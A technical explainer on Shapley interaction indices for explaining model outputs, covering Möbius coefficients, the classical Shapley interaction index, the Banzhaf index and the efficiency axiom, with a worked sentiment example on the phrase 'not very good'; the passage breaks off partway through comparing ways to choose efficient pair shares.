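# Shapley interaction indices and the Shapley Taylor index: axioms, efficiency and the recovery of a function's coefficients

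## Set functions, Shapley values and what a function's coefficients are

A Shapley interaction index is a rule for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It assigns each small set of input features, such as a pair of words in a sentence, a number that measures how much of the output comes from those features acting together. The idea grew out of the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Machine-learning researchers later applied it to models by treating the features as the participants and the model's output as the proceeds. But the Shapley value gives only one number per feature, so it can't separately describe the effects of combinations of features.

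Several indices are meant to capture the rest. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens axiomatized the classical one, the Shapley interaction index, in 1999. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, replaced one of those axioms and obtained a different index. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, derived a third from the problem of approximating the model. All three reduce to the Shapley value when restricted to single features, but they can give different values for pairs, sometimes with different signs. Comparing them requires knowing what kind of function they explain and in what sense that function has coefficients that an index could get right or wrong.

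### From one prediction to a set function

Let f be a model, x an input with n features, and N the set of those features. An index works on a set function v rather than on f directly. The function v assigns a number to each of the 2^n subsets of N, where v(S) is the model's output on x when only the features in S are present. So v(N) is the actual prediction, and v(∅) is the output when every feature is absent.

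Most models cannot take an input with missing features, so we have to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and found that they do so in quite different ways. Some replace the features with zeros or default values, some average the output over many replacement values, and some train a separate model for every subset of features. In their framework, this choice is independent of how a method then summarizes the values v(S), which is the only step an interaction index specifies.

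The simplest choice is a baseline, a second input x′ whose values replace those of the absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write this as v(S) = f(x_S; x′_{N∖S}), where the features in S keep their values from x and the others take theirs from x′. In a sentiment model, Dhamdhere and colleagues set an absent word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network) to zero. In a model of house prices, they use each feature's average in the training data as the baseline.

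Neither kind of baseline is neutral. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zeros baseline can produce odd results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. For example, nobody has a height of zero. With an average baseline, a person of exactly average height gets an attribution of zero for height, however heavily the model relies on height.

The alternative is to average over replacement values. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) distinguishes two versions. The marginal version draws the missing values from their distribution in the data, regardless of the features that are present. The conditional version draws them from their distribution given the features that are present. The choice matters because the conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, as in an example from Sundararajan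 and Najmi. The model is f(x, y) = y², which doesn't depend on x. In the data, (1, 1) and (1, 2) are about equally common and (5, 5) is extremely rare. At the input (5, 5) the output is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Under the conditional version, v({x}) and v({y}) are both 25, because x = 5 occurs only in the rare case. The two features therefore share the difference of 22.5 equally, and x receives 11.25. With a baseline, x receives 0. Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model of diabetes progression in which seven of the ten features had no influence on the output, and the conditional version still gave those seven non-zero attributions.

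All of the indices take v as given, so their results describe the model together with the method used to remove features. Changing the baseline can change v.

### The Shapley value and its axioms

Start with no features present and add them one at a time in some order. Each addition changes the output by some amount, which is the marginal contribution of that feature in that order. The Shapley value of feature i is its average marginal contribution over all n! orders. As a formula:

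φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The weight in the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, because there are s! ways to arrange the features before i and (n − s − 1)! ways to arrange those after it.

Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable recipe among many. What sets it apart is a uniqueness result. The Shapley value is the only rule giving one number per feature that satisfies these four axioms:

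- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two set functions, the attributions for v are the same weighted sum of the attributions for the two.
- Symmetry: if two features make the same difference in every context, they get the same number.
- Dummy: if adding a feature never changes v, that feature gets zero.
- Efficiency: the numbers for all features sum to v(N) − v(∅).

Shapley used three axioms rather than four, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*. His first axiom covers both efficiency and dummy. Some papers state the dummy axiom in a stronger form. Dhamdhere and colleagues define a dummy feature as one that adds the same amount in every context, and their axiom assigns it exactly that amount.

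Sundararajan and Najmi defend efficiency as part of the problem, since the aim is to apportion the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. They justify linearity by arguing that attributions force a linear form onto the function, so any linear structure it already has should be preserved. They also point out that the uniqueness result is limited, because the axioms constrain the attributions for a given v but do not determine which v to use. In the y² example above, the conditional version satisfies every axiom with respect to v but is still misleading about f.

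### What two numbers leave out

In an invented example, a sentiment model scores the phrase "not good" and its parts as v(∅) = 0, v(not) = −0.1, v(good) = 0.6 and v(not good) = −0.5. If "not" comes first, it contributes −0.1 and "good" then contributes −0.4. If "good" comes first, it contributes 0.6 and "not" then contributes −1.1. The averages over the two orders are −0.6 for "not" and 0.1 for "good", and they sum to −0.5, as efficiency requires.

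By itself, "not" hardly changes the output (−0.1), while "good" clearly raises it (0.6). These separate effects add up to 0.5, but the output is −0.5. The difference of −1.0 is the interaction between the two words. Each Shapley value is the word's own effect plus half of this interaction: −0.1 − 0.5 = −0.6 for "not" and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 for "good". A reader who saw only the Shapley values would therefore wrongly conclude that "not" is strongly negative by itself and "good" nearly neutral.

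The interaction cannot be recovered from the Shapley values. A second model with v(not) = −0.6, v(good) = 0.1 and v(not good) = −0.5 has the same Shapley values but no interaction. For any number c, there is a set function with interaction c and these two Shapley values. Grabisch (2015), in *Bases and transforms of set functions*, solves the general problem of finding all set functions that share a given set of Shapley values. If v(∅) = 0, the solutions for n features have 2^n − n − 1 free parameters, which is one for two features and 1,013 for ten.

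Dhamdhere and colleagues use negation to motivate measuring interactions, which the Shapley value does not do. A sentiment model that handles "not good" properly should show a sizeable interaction between the two words, and they say the network needs fixing if it shows none.

### Discrete derivatives

The −1.0 is an instance of a discrete derivative. For two features i and j and a context T (a set of other features that are already present), it is

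Δ_{ij} v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

It measures how much the presence of i changes the marginal contribution of j. Tsai and colleagues interpret a positive value to mean that each feature raises the other's contribution in the context T, and a negative value to mean that each lowers it. The value is zero if the two features do not interact in that context.

The interaction between "not" and "good" can depend on which other words are present. Suppose the phrase is extended to "not very good", with v(very) = 0, v(very good) = 0.9, v(not very) = −0.1 and v(not very good) = −0.3. Without "very", the discrete derivative for "not" and "good" is −1.0, as before. With "very", it is −0.3 + 0.1 − 0.9 + 0 = −1.1. An interaction index has to combine these values, one for each context, into a single number.

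For larger sets, the definition repeats the same step. The discrete derivative for three features is the amount by which the third changes the discrete derivative of the first two, which for the three words is −1.1 − (−1.0) = −0.1. Written out for a general set S and a context T that shares no features with it, the result is

Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^{s − l} v(T ∪ L)

where l is the size of L. The full set enters with a plus sign, the sets with one feature fewer enter with a minus sign, and the signs go on alternating. This number is the joint effect of adding all of S to T, beyond the effects of adding only some of it.

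### AND functions and Möbius coefficients

The usual way to check whether an index gets the interactions right is to compare it with a decomposition of v into very simple parts. For a set of features T, the AND function u_T is 1 when all features in T are present and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call it a unanimity game because a coalition has value only if it includes every member of T. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that, in machine-learning terms, it is a model consisting of a single feature cross. The AND function of the empty set is 1 everywhere and serves as the constant term.

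Every set function is a weighted sum of AND functions, in exactly one way:

v(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ N} a(T) u_T(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} a(T)

The second equality holds because u_T(S) is 1 precisely when T lies inside S. The reason for the uniqueness is easy to see by filling in the weights from the smallest sets upwards. For the empty set the equation reads v(∅) = a(∅), so that weight is fixed. For a single feature it reads v({i}) = a(∅) + a({i}), which fixes a({i}). Each further set S brings in one new equation and one new unknown, a(S), because the weights of all its smaller subsets are already in place. After 2^n steps all the weights are fixed, with no freedom anywhere and no equation left over. Solving the equations gives

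a(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{s − t} v(T)

which is the discrete derivative of S in the empty context, Δ_S v(∅).

The weights a(T) are the Möbius coefficients of v. Game theorists also call them Harsanyi dividends or, as Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens report in *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function with Applications to Game Theory*, the dividends of the coalitions. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) works out the two-feature case. If v takes the values α, β, γ and δ on the empty set, the first feature, the second feature and the pair, then the coefficients are α, β − α, γ − α and δ − β − γ + α. For "not good" this gives 0, −0.1, 0.6 and −1.0. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) applies the same subtraction to a two-feature model to separate the effect of the first feature, the effect of the second (which is zero) and a joint term.

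For "not very good" the full list is as follows.

| Words present | v | Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| very | 0 | 0 |
| good | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| not, very | −0.1 | 0 |
| not, good | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| very, good | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| not, very, good | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The coefficients are easier to interpret than the values. The word "very" has no effect alone, strengthens "good" by 0.3, and has an extra effect of −0.1 when all three words occur together. The coefficients also explain the two discrete derivatives found earlier, because Δ_S v(T) is the sum of a(S ∪ L) over all subsets L of T. The derivative for "not" and "good" is therefore −1.0 without "very" and −1.0 − 0.1 = −1.1 with it.

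A pair of features can have a negative coefficient even when neither feature ever lowers the output. For example, a function that is 1 when at least one of two features is present, and 0 otherwise, has coefficients of 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair. The −1 corrects for double counting, since the second feature doesn't change the output once the first is present.

These weights are partly arbitrary as a description of a model, because they depend on the choice of basis. AND functions are one basis for set functions, in the sense of linear algebra, and Grabisch lists several others. One consists of functions that are 1 when at least one feature of T is present. In that basis "not good" has the weights −1.1 for "not", −0.4 for "good" and +1.0 for the pair. Another is the Walsh basis, which codes presence and absence as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and there the pair has a weight of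 −0.25. All three bases reproduce the same four outputs exactly. The main reason to use AND functions is that they match the usual way of writing a model with cross terms. In the polynomial −0.1·x₁ + 0.6·x₂ − 1.0·x₁x₂, where each variable is 1 for a present word and 0 for an absent one, the Möbius coefficients are the numbers in front of the terms. From here on, "the coefficients of a function" means its Möbius coefficients.

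That polynomial can also be evaluated when the variables lie between 0 and 1, and it is then called the multilinear extension of v, which Guillermo Owen introduced into game theory in 1972. Its value at (x₁, …, x_n) is the expected value of v when each feature i is present independently with probability x_i. Discrete derivatives become ordinary partial derivatives, and the Shapley value of a feature is the average of its partial derivative along the diagonal from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1). For "not", the partial derivative is −0.1 − x₂, and its average as x₂ runs from 0 to 1 is −0.6, which is the Shapley value of "not".

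### What linearity buys

Suppose that an index satisfies linearity. Since v is the sum of the terms a(T) u_T, the number that the index gives to a set S must be

I_S(v) = Σ_{T ⊆ N} a(T) I_S(u_T)

The coefficients a(T) come from the model, and the index contributes only the numbers I_S(u_T). The index's values on each AND function u_T therefore determine its values on every set function.

The Shapley value shows how much this simplifies matters. Apply the axioms to u_T. Features outside T never change its value, so by the dummy axiom they get zero. The features inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal amounts. Those amounts sum to 1 by efficiency, which makes them 1/t each. (The constant u_∅ gives nothing to anyone.) The random orders lead to the same place: u_T jumps from 0 to 1 when the last member of T comes in, and each member is last in a fraction 1/t of the orders.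 Linearity then gives

φ_i = Σ_{T ∋ i} a(T) / t

The Shapley value splits every coefficient equally among the features involved. *Faith-Shap* and *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* rely on this kind of reduction to AND functions, and *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) reaches the same expression from the marginal contributions. The reduction also proves the uniqueness result, because the axioms determine the value at every step. In the three-word phrase, the Shapley value of "not" is −0.1 − 1.0/2 − 0.1/3, or about −0.63. This total includes half of a two-word interaction and a third of the three-word interaction, but these parts can't be recovered from the total alone.

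The same simplification applies to indices that cover pairs and larger sets. If such an index also treats features symmetrically and gives zero to any set that contains a dummy feature, then I_S(u_T) is zero unless S is a subset of T, and otherwise depends only on the sizes of S and T. For a fixed number of features, the index is therefore determined by a short table of the shares that a set of s features receives from an AND function of t features that include those s.

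### Too many coefficients

The coefficients reproduce v exactly and could in principle be published instead of the indices, but there are 2^n of them, which is 1,048,576 for a sentence of 20 words. That is too many for anyone to read. Covert and colleagues observe about feature removal in general that a summary is unavoidable once the number of combinations grows exponentially.

All interaction indices summarize a function by fixing an order of explanation k, the largest size of feature set that receives a number. For an input of 20 words, k = 1 gives 20 numbers, k = 2 gives 210 and k = 3 gives 1,350. For most purposes people choose k = 2, which is enough to capture the interaction between "not" and "good" and gives a result that fits on a page.

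But the coefficients of larger sets still contribute to the output when an explanation omits them. In "not very good", an explanation of order 2 leaves out the −0.1 that belongs to all three words. The other coefficients stay the same, but they sum to −0.2 when the output is −0.3. In a large network with many strong high-order interactions, the missing part could be most of the output. Leaving terms out is also a poor approximation because AND functions are not orthogonal, as Grabisch points out. They overlap, so smaller ones can partly imitate a larger one. For example, dropping the pair's term from u_{12} leaves a function that is zero everywhere. Giving each of the two features a weight of one half instead reproduces u_{12} exactly when both or neither are present and misses by one half when only one is, which is closer overall.

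The other option is to distribute the −0.1 among the terms that the index includes, but then at least some of those terms no longer equal the function's coefficients. The −0.1 could go to the three pairs alone or to the single words as well, and the shares need not sum to one. The four axioms determine the shares when k = 1, but when k is 2 or more, someone must also choose what an AND function of t features contributes to the subsets of those features when t is larger than k.

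## The classical Shapley interaction index

The classical index measures the interaction within a set S by averaging the discrete derivative Δ_S v(T) over every context T with fixed weights. These weights determine how much the index assigns to each subset for an AND function.

### Origins in game theory and decision making

The index for pairs is much older than the axioms for it. In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* (2006), Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal trace the first attempt at such an index to Owen's *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (1972), which covered games where separate groups never lose by joining. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered the formula in 1993 and presented it in Japanese at a symposium on fuzzy systems.

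Murofushi and Soneda worked on decisions with several criteria rather than on games. In their setting, N might contain the price, safety and comfort of a car, and v(S) is the weight a buyer gives to the criteria in S taken together. According to Marichal and Roubens, in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, Murofushi and Soneda borrowed concepts from multiattribute utility theory and interpreted the formula as the average added value of putting two criteria together. As *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) explains, a positive value means the overall score behaves roughly like a minimum, so an option has to do well on both criteria, while a negative value means it behaves like a maximum, so doing well on one is enough.

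Grabisch extended the index to sets of any size in 1997, and Grabisch and Roubens gave its axioms in 1999 in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody in cooperative game theory had considered interaction before, but Owen had already studied interaction between pairs.

### The formula and the fused player

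For a set S of s features, the Shapley interaction index (SII) is

I_S(v) = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} [ (n − s − t)! t! / (n − s + 1)! ] · Δ_S v(T)

When S is a single feature, this is the formula for the Shapley value. For larger sets, the weights come from almost the same random process, which Dhamdhere and colleagues describe in a footnote. The process fuses the members of S into one artificial player, puts the players in a random order, and evaluates Δ_S at the set of features that come before the fused player. Fusing S leaves n − s + 1 players, and counting their orders as for the Shapley value gives the weight in the formula.

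In "not very good", the pair "not" and "good" becomes one player and "very" is the other. The discrete derivative is −1.0 when the fused player comes first and −1.1 when it comes second. The index for the pair is the average of these values, −1.05.

The fused player is equally likely to occupy each of the n − s + 1 positions, so each context size gets the same total weight. This also follows from the formula, since there are (n − s)!/(t!(n − s − t)!) contexts of size t, and multiplying this number by the weight of each one gives 1/(n − s + 1) for every t. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, therefore describe drawing a context by first choosing a size uniformly at random and then choosing uniformly among the contexts of that size.

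The index gives every context size the same total weight, so individual contexts get very unequal weights. For a pair of words in a 20-word sentence, the other 18 words form contexts of 19 different sizes. The empty context is the only one of its size, so it gets 1/19 of the weight, as does the context of all 18 words. The 48,620 contexts of nine words split 1/19 between them. The index is therefore quite sensitive to how the model behaves on nearly empty inputs, which for many models look nothing like the training data.

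Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, use the equal weighting to split the index for a pair into parts. If I^(m) is the plain average of the discrete derivative over all contexts of m features, then

I_{ij}(v) = [ 1/(n − 1) ] · Σ_{m=0}^{n−2} I^(m)_{ij}(v)

Their example is an image classifier applied to a face, with the two eyes as the pair. At small m, the eyes appear with only a few other pixels, so the term measures an interaction that doesn't depend on the overall structure of the face. At large m, most of the face is visible. Unlike the single number I_{ij}, the separate terms show whether the interaction depends on that context.

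### The response to an AND function

The fused player also gives the shares for an AND function u_T without any summation. Suppose first that S lies inside T. In a context C, the discrete derivative Δ_S u_T(C) is 1 if C contains all the other members of T, and 0 otherwise. So the index of S is the probability that the t − s other members of T all come before the fused player. Together with the fused player they are t − s + 1 players, and each is equally likely to be the last of them. The probability is therefore

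I_S(u_T) = 1/(t − s + 1)

If S is not inside T, it contains at least one dummy feature and the index is zero. Linearity extends the result to every set function:

I_S(v) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} a(T) / (t − s + 1)

(Marichal and Roubens at one point print the denominator as t + s − 1. This is a misprint, since they use t − s + 1 in a later proof.)

The shares for AND functions of up to four features are as follows.

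| Size t of the AND function | Each feature | Each pair | Each triple | The set of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | | |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The index of a set is the sum of its own Möbius coefficient, half the coefficient of each superset with one additional feature, a third of the coefficient of each superset with two additional features, and so on. For an AND function, the single features' values already sum to the function's full value. Including the pairs adds to this total, so the index fails efficiency once k exceeds 1.

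In "not very good", the three-word coefficient of −0.1 adds −0.05 to every pair. The index is −1.05 for "not" and "good", 0.25 for "very" and "good" (whose coefficient is 0.3), and −0.05 for "not" and "very". The coefficient of "not" and "very" is zero because the two don't interact when no other words are present, so their index comes entirely from contexts that include "good".

### An integral along the diagonal

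There is another way to produce a random order. Give every player an arrival time, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and sort the players by time. If the fused player arrives at time x, each other feature has already arrived with probability x, independently of the rest. This is the situation that the multilinear extension g describes at the diagonal point (x, …, x). The expected discrete derivative is the partial derivative of g with respect to all the variables in S, evaluated at that point, and averaging over the arrival time gives

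I_S(v) = ∫₀¹ (∂^s g / ∂x_S)(x, …, x) dx

Here ∂^s g / ∂x_S is the derivative of g taken once with respect to each variable in S. Owen first gave the formula for single features, and Grabisch and colleagues proved it for sets of any size.

The integral gives the same shares. Differentiating the product of the variables in T with respect to those in S leaves the product of the other t − s variables. On the diagonal this product equals x^(t−s), and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1/(t − s + 1). For "not" and "good", the mixed derivative is −1.0 − 0.1·x, where x is the probability that "very" is present. Its integral is −1.05.

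### The recursive axiom

So far the weights depend on the choice of a random process. Grabisch and Roubens instead derive them from axioms, which they add one at a time. Linearity makes I_S(v) a weighted sum of the values of v. Their dummy axiom assigns zero to any set of two or more features that contains a dummy. This forces the values of v to combine into discrete derivatives, with one weight for each context. Symmetry makes each weight depend only on the sizes s, t and n.

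These axioms do not connect the weights for pairs to those for single features. Requiring single features to receive their Shapley values fixes the weights only for s = 1. For example, a rule could use Shapley values for single features and Möbius coefficients for all larger sets without violating any axiom so far.

The recursive axiom supplies the missing connection. In words, the interaction within S equals the interaction among the other members of S when feature j is always present, minus their interaction when j is always absent. In symbols, for every S with at least two members and every j in S,

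I_S(v) = I_{S∖{j}}(v^{+j}) − I_{S∖{j}}(v^{−j})

Both functions on the right are defined on the n − 1 features other than j. The first is v^{+j}(T) = v(T ∪ {j}) − v({j}). Subtracting v({j}) serves only to make the function zero at the empty set. The second, v^{−j}(T) = v(T), is v restricted to sets without j.

Under the axiom, the interaction of a pair is the difference between two Shapley values. In the pair "not" and "good", let "good" be j. When "good" is always present, adding "not" changes the output by −1.1 without "very" and by −1.2 with it, so the Shapley value of "not" is −1.15. When "good" is always absent, adding "not" changes the output by −0.1 with or without "very", so its Shapley value is −0.1. The interaction is therefore −1.15 − (−0.1) = −1.05, as before.

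The recursion axiom fixes the higher orders because both terms on the right average over the same contexts T, the subsets of N∖S, with the same weights. Subtracting them term by term gives Δ_{S∖{j}} v(T ∪ {j}) − Δ_{S∖{j}} v(T), which is Δ_S v(T). So a context of t features has the same weight for a set of s features among n as for a set of s − 1 among n − 1. Repeating this step s − 1 times leads to a single feature among n − s + 1, where the Shapley value's weight is t!(n − s − t)!/(n − s + 1)!, the same as in the formula. Fujimoto and colleagues remark that, given the recursion, the other axioms are needed only for single features.

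Grabisch and Roubens also state a version based on fusion. For a pair i and j, the interaction is the value of the fused player, minus the value of i when j is absent, minus the value of j when i is absent. In the example, the fused "not good" has a Shapley value of −0.4, "not" without "good" has −0.1, and "good" without "not" has 0.75, so the interaction is again −0.4 + 0.1 − 0.75 = −1.05. For a larger set S, this version subtracts from the value of the fused player the interactions of all smaller non-empty subsets of S, each computed with the rest of S absent. The two versions are equivalent under linearity, dummy and symmetry.

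### Partnerships instead of recursion

Tsai and colleagues object that the recursive axiom is there to make the index unique. Shapley's axioms specify the values for certain functions, such as zero for a feature that never matters, whereas the recursive axiom only specifies how to compute higher orders from lower ones. Tsai and colleagues argue that this convenience may sacrifice other properties. Fujimoto and colleagues, who work on the classical index, also criticize the axiom as rather technical and "tailor-made", and they set out to do without it.

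Their replacement is based on partnerships. A partnership is a set P of features that has an effect only as a whole, so adding some but not all of its members never changes v. When P is a partnership, most terms of its discrete derivative cancel, which leaves v(T ∪ P) − v(T). This is the marginal contribution of P as a single player. The new axiom, reduced-partnership-consistency, therefore requires the interaction within a partnership to equal the value of the fused player in the fused game:

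I_P(v) = I_{[P]}(v_{[P]})

where [P] is the fused player and v_{[P]} is v after the fusion.

This is enough to determine the shares. Every non-empty subset S of T is a partnership in the AND function u_T, because u_T stays at zero until all of S is present. Fusing S into a single player turns u_T into an AND function of t − s + 1 players, each with a Shapley value of 1/(t − s + 1). By the new axiom, the index of S is also 1/(t − s + 1).

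The other axioms in their theorem are additivity, symmetry, the dummy axiom, efficiency for single features and two monotonicity conditions. The first requires single-feature values to be non-negative when adding a feature never lowers v. The second, k-monotonicity, requires the index to be non-negative for sets of two to k features when the discrete derivatives of all such sets are non-negative in every context. None of the theorem's axioms is recursive.

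This answers much of the objection, since the partnership axiom specifies the index directly on a class of simple functions. But Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the partnership axiom is equivalent to the recursive axiom under linearity, symmetry and a version of the dummy axiom for partnerships. Someone who rejects the consequences of the recursive axiom therefore has the same reason to reject the partnership axiom.

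A different axiom about partnerships requires the index of a partnership to be a fixed multiple of the index of any one of its members, where the multiple depends only on the partnership's size. Together with efficiency for single features and the remaining axioms, this yields the chaining interaction index of Marichal and Roubens, which gives S a share of s/t. A pair inside a three-feature AND function receives 2/3 under this index, compared with 1/2 under the classical index. As Fujimoto and colleagues point out, the chaining index counts the members of S individually, as s out of t, while the classical index counts S as one representative among t − s + 1. Both indices agree with the Shapley value on single features, so the arguments for the Shapley value don't favor either one.

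### The Banzhaf index and other averages

The chaining index and the classical index belong to a family that Grabisch and Roubens named cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices. Each member has the form

I_S(v) = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} p_t^s(n) Δ_S v(T)

where the weights are non-negative, depend only on the sizes s, t and n, and sum to 1 over all contexts. The Möbius coefficient is a member too, since it is the discrete derivative in the empty context.

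The best-known alternative is the Banzhaf interaction index, which gives all 2^(n−s) contexts the same weight. It extends the Banzhaf value, which is the unweighted average of a single feature's marginal contributions over all contexts. Grabisch and Roubens show that their axioms lead to this index if the single-feature values are Banzhaf values instead of Shapley values. The Banzhaf value is not efficient, but it satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that the values of two features sum to the value of the player obtained by fusing them.

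The Banzhaf index weights all contexts equally, so its average mostly reflects medium-sized contexts, which are the most common. For a pair of words in a 20-word sentence, contexts of 6 to 12 other words get about 90% of the weight in the Banzhaf index but only about 37% (7/19) in the classical index. Interactions among many features also count for much less in the Banzhaf index. Each pair of features in a 12-feature AND function gets 1/11 under the classical index and 1/1,024 under the Banzhaf index.

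Fujimoto and colleagues prove that every index in the family is an average of the mixed derivative of g along the diagonal, and that the indices differ only in how they weight the points between 0 and 1. Choosing an index therefore means deciding how likely the other features are to be present when we measure the interaction. The table applies this to "not" and "good" in the three-word phrase.

| Index | Position on the diagonal | Share of S in u_T | "not" and "good" |
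|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 (no other features) | 1 if t = s, otherwise 0 | −1.00 |
| Shapley interaction | uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/(t − s + 1) | −1.05 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2 | 1/2^(t−s) | −1.05 |
| Chaining interaction | from 0 to 1, more weight near 1 | s/t | −1.07 |
| Co-Möbius coefficient | 1 (all other features) | 1 | −1.10 |

The differences are small here because only one word is left to form a context and the three-word coefficient is weak. With many features and strong high-order interactions, the first and last rows can differ in sign.

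### What the average measures

The classical index measures the average synergy of a group S, meaning how much its members gain or lose by acting together, averaged over the possible combinations of other features present. Because it is an average, it lies between the smallest and largest discrete derivatives of S. If two features strengthen each other in every context, their index is positive.

A value near zero is harder to interpret. In the function x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₂x₃, the first two features have a discrete derivative of 1 when the third is absent and −1 when it is present, so their index is zero even though they interact in both cases. Fujimoto and colleagues add that, for sets of three or more, a zero rules out only simultaneous interaction among all the members, on average. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, for example, the index of the triple is zero, although the first and second features interact, as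 do the second and third.

The index of a set also doesn't depend on the order of explanation k. The pair "not" and "good" has a value of −1.05 whether the explanation stops at pairs or continues to triples, so a user can compute the pairs first and add larger sets later without revising anything. This makes the index convenient for studying one particular group of features. Tsai and colleagues see this as a shortcoming, because they want the values to depend on the largest set size in the explanation.

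## The efficiency axiom for interactions and why it does not single out one index

For "not very good", the classical index gives −1.05 to the pair "not" and "good", although the model's output is only −0.3. Someone trying to explain the −0.3 would expect the values for the words and pairs to add up to it. The efficiency axiom ensures that the Shapley values of the single words do. Dhamdhere et al. and Tsai et al. both extend that axiom to larger sets.

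### The axiom and what it guarantees

An index of order k is efficient if, for every set function v,

Σ_{S ⊆ N, 1 ≤ s ≤ k} I_S(v) = v(N) − v(∅)

The sum covers every feature, every pair, and so on up to sets of k features. With k = 1, this is the ordinary efficiency axiom for the Shapley value. Tsai and colleagues also give the empty set a term equal to v(∅), so all the terms add up to the prediction v(N).

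*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) defines efficiency relative to a maximum order, because an index can be efficient at one order and not at another. The Möbius coefficients, for example, are efficient at order n, since the coefficients of all nonempty sets sum to v(N) − v(∅). At lower orders they usually aren't, because the sum leaves out the coefficients of larger sets.

The terms of an efficient index can be read as shares of the prediction, although a term can be negative or larger than the total. Tsai and colleagues interpret the term for S as the group S's contribution to the total, and Dhamdhere and colleagues report the interactions in their sentiment model as fractions of the total change.

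The axiom is a single equation about the full set N. It doesn't require the terms inside a smaller set S to sum to anything close to v(S). For example, the three Shapley values for "not very good" sum to −0.3, as the axiom requires, but the value for "not" is −0.63, while the model scores "not" by itself at −0.1. An index can therefore be efficient and still fit the function badly on every subset except the full one.

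### Why the classical index is not efficient

The Shapley values in the classical index already sum to the total, so the index is efficient at a higher order only if its remaining terms sum to zero. Tsai and colleagues point out that in general they don't.

For an AND function of t features, the classical index gives each pair 1/(t − 1), so the t(t − 1)/2 pairs get t/2 in total. The single features get 1 in total. The values up to order 2 therefore sum to 1 + t/2, but efficiency requires 1. In the three-word phrase, the Shapley values sum to −0.30 and the pairs to −0.85, so the total is −1.15 instead of the required −0.30.

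### One equation with several unknowns

Suppose we replace the recursive axiom, which tied the pairs to the Shapley values, with efficiency. Linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency determine the index for k = 1 but not for k = 2. We can use AND functions to see why.

Linearity, symmetry and dummy again reduce the index to its shares of each AND function u_T. Each of the t features in T gets the same amount a, each pair inside T gets the same amount b, and all other terms are zero. Efficiency then requires

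t·a + (t(t − 1)/2)·b = 1

If t = 1, there are no pairs, so a = 1. For every larger t, there are two unknowns and one equation, so we can choose any b and set a = 1/t − (t − 1)b/2. We can choose b separately for each t from 2 to n, which gives 19 free numbers for an input of 20 features. At orders k > 2 there is more freedom, because an AND function of t ≥ k features has k unknown amounts and still only one equation.

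Some of the solutions are absurd. With b = 0, the index satisfies all four axioms at order 2, yet every pair gets zero and the single features keep their Shapley values, even when the function is nothing but an interaction between two features. With b = 1,000, for an AND function of two features, the pair gets 1,000 and each feature gets −499.5, so the total is still 1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to the overlap between single features and pairs, which means that value can be shifted from one to the other without changing the total. For example, an index for an AND function of three features could assign 0.1 less to each of the three pairs and 0.1 more to each of the three features.

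Dividing the equation by t shows what all the solutions have in common:

a + (t − 1)b/2 = 1/t

Each feature in T belongs to t − 1 of the pairs, so its own term plus half of its pair terms equals its Shapley value. By linearity, this holds for every set function. All order-2 indices that satisfy the four axioms therefore give the same Shapley values when we split each pair term equally between its two features. They differ only in how much of each Shapley value they assign to the pair terms.

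### Two ways to choose the shares

The corrected SII keeps the pair values of the classical index and adjusts the single features. With b = 1/(t − 1), the equation gives

a = 1/t − 1/2 for t ≥ 2

For an AND function of two features, a is 0 and b is 1, so the whole amount goes to the pair. For an AND function of three features, each pair gets 1/2 and each feature gets −1/6. The pairs sum to 3/2, and the negative amounts for the features bring the total down to 1.

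Dhamdhere and colleagues mention a different solution in a footnote to the version of their paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML. The solution is to apply the Shapley value twice. The word "not" has a Shapley value in every shortened version of the phrase, counted as zero when "not" itself is missing. This gives one number for each subset of words, so it is a set function with Shapley values of its own. These measure how much each word, including "not" itself, contributes to the Shapley value of "not".

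For an AND function u_T, the Shapley value of a member is 1/t when all of T is available and 0 otherwise. This is the function u_T multiplied by 1/t, so its own Shapley values are 1/t² for each member of T. Doing this for every member produces a t × t table in which every entry is 1/t². A feature has one entry, on the diagonal, and a pair has two, one for each order of its members. Adding the two entries gives

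a = 1/t² and b = 2/t²

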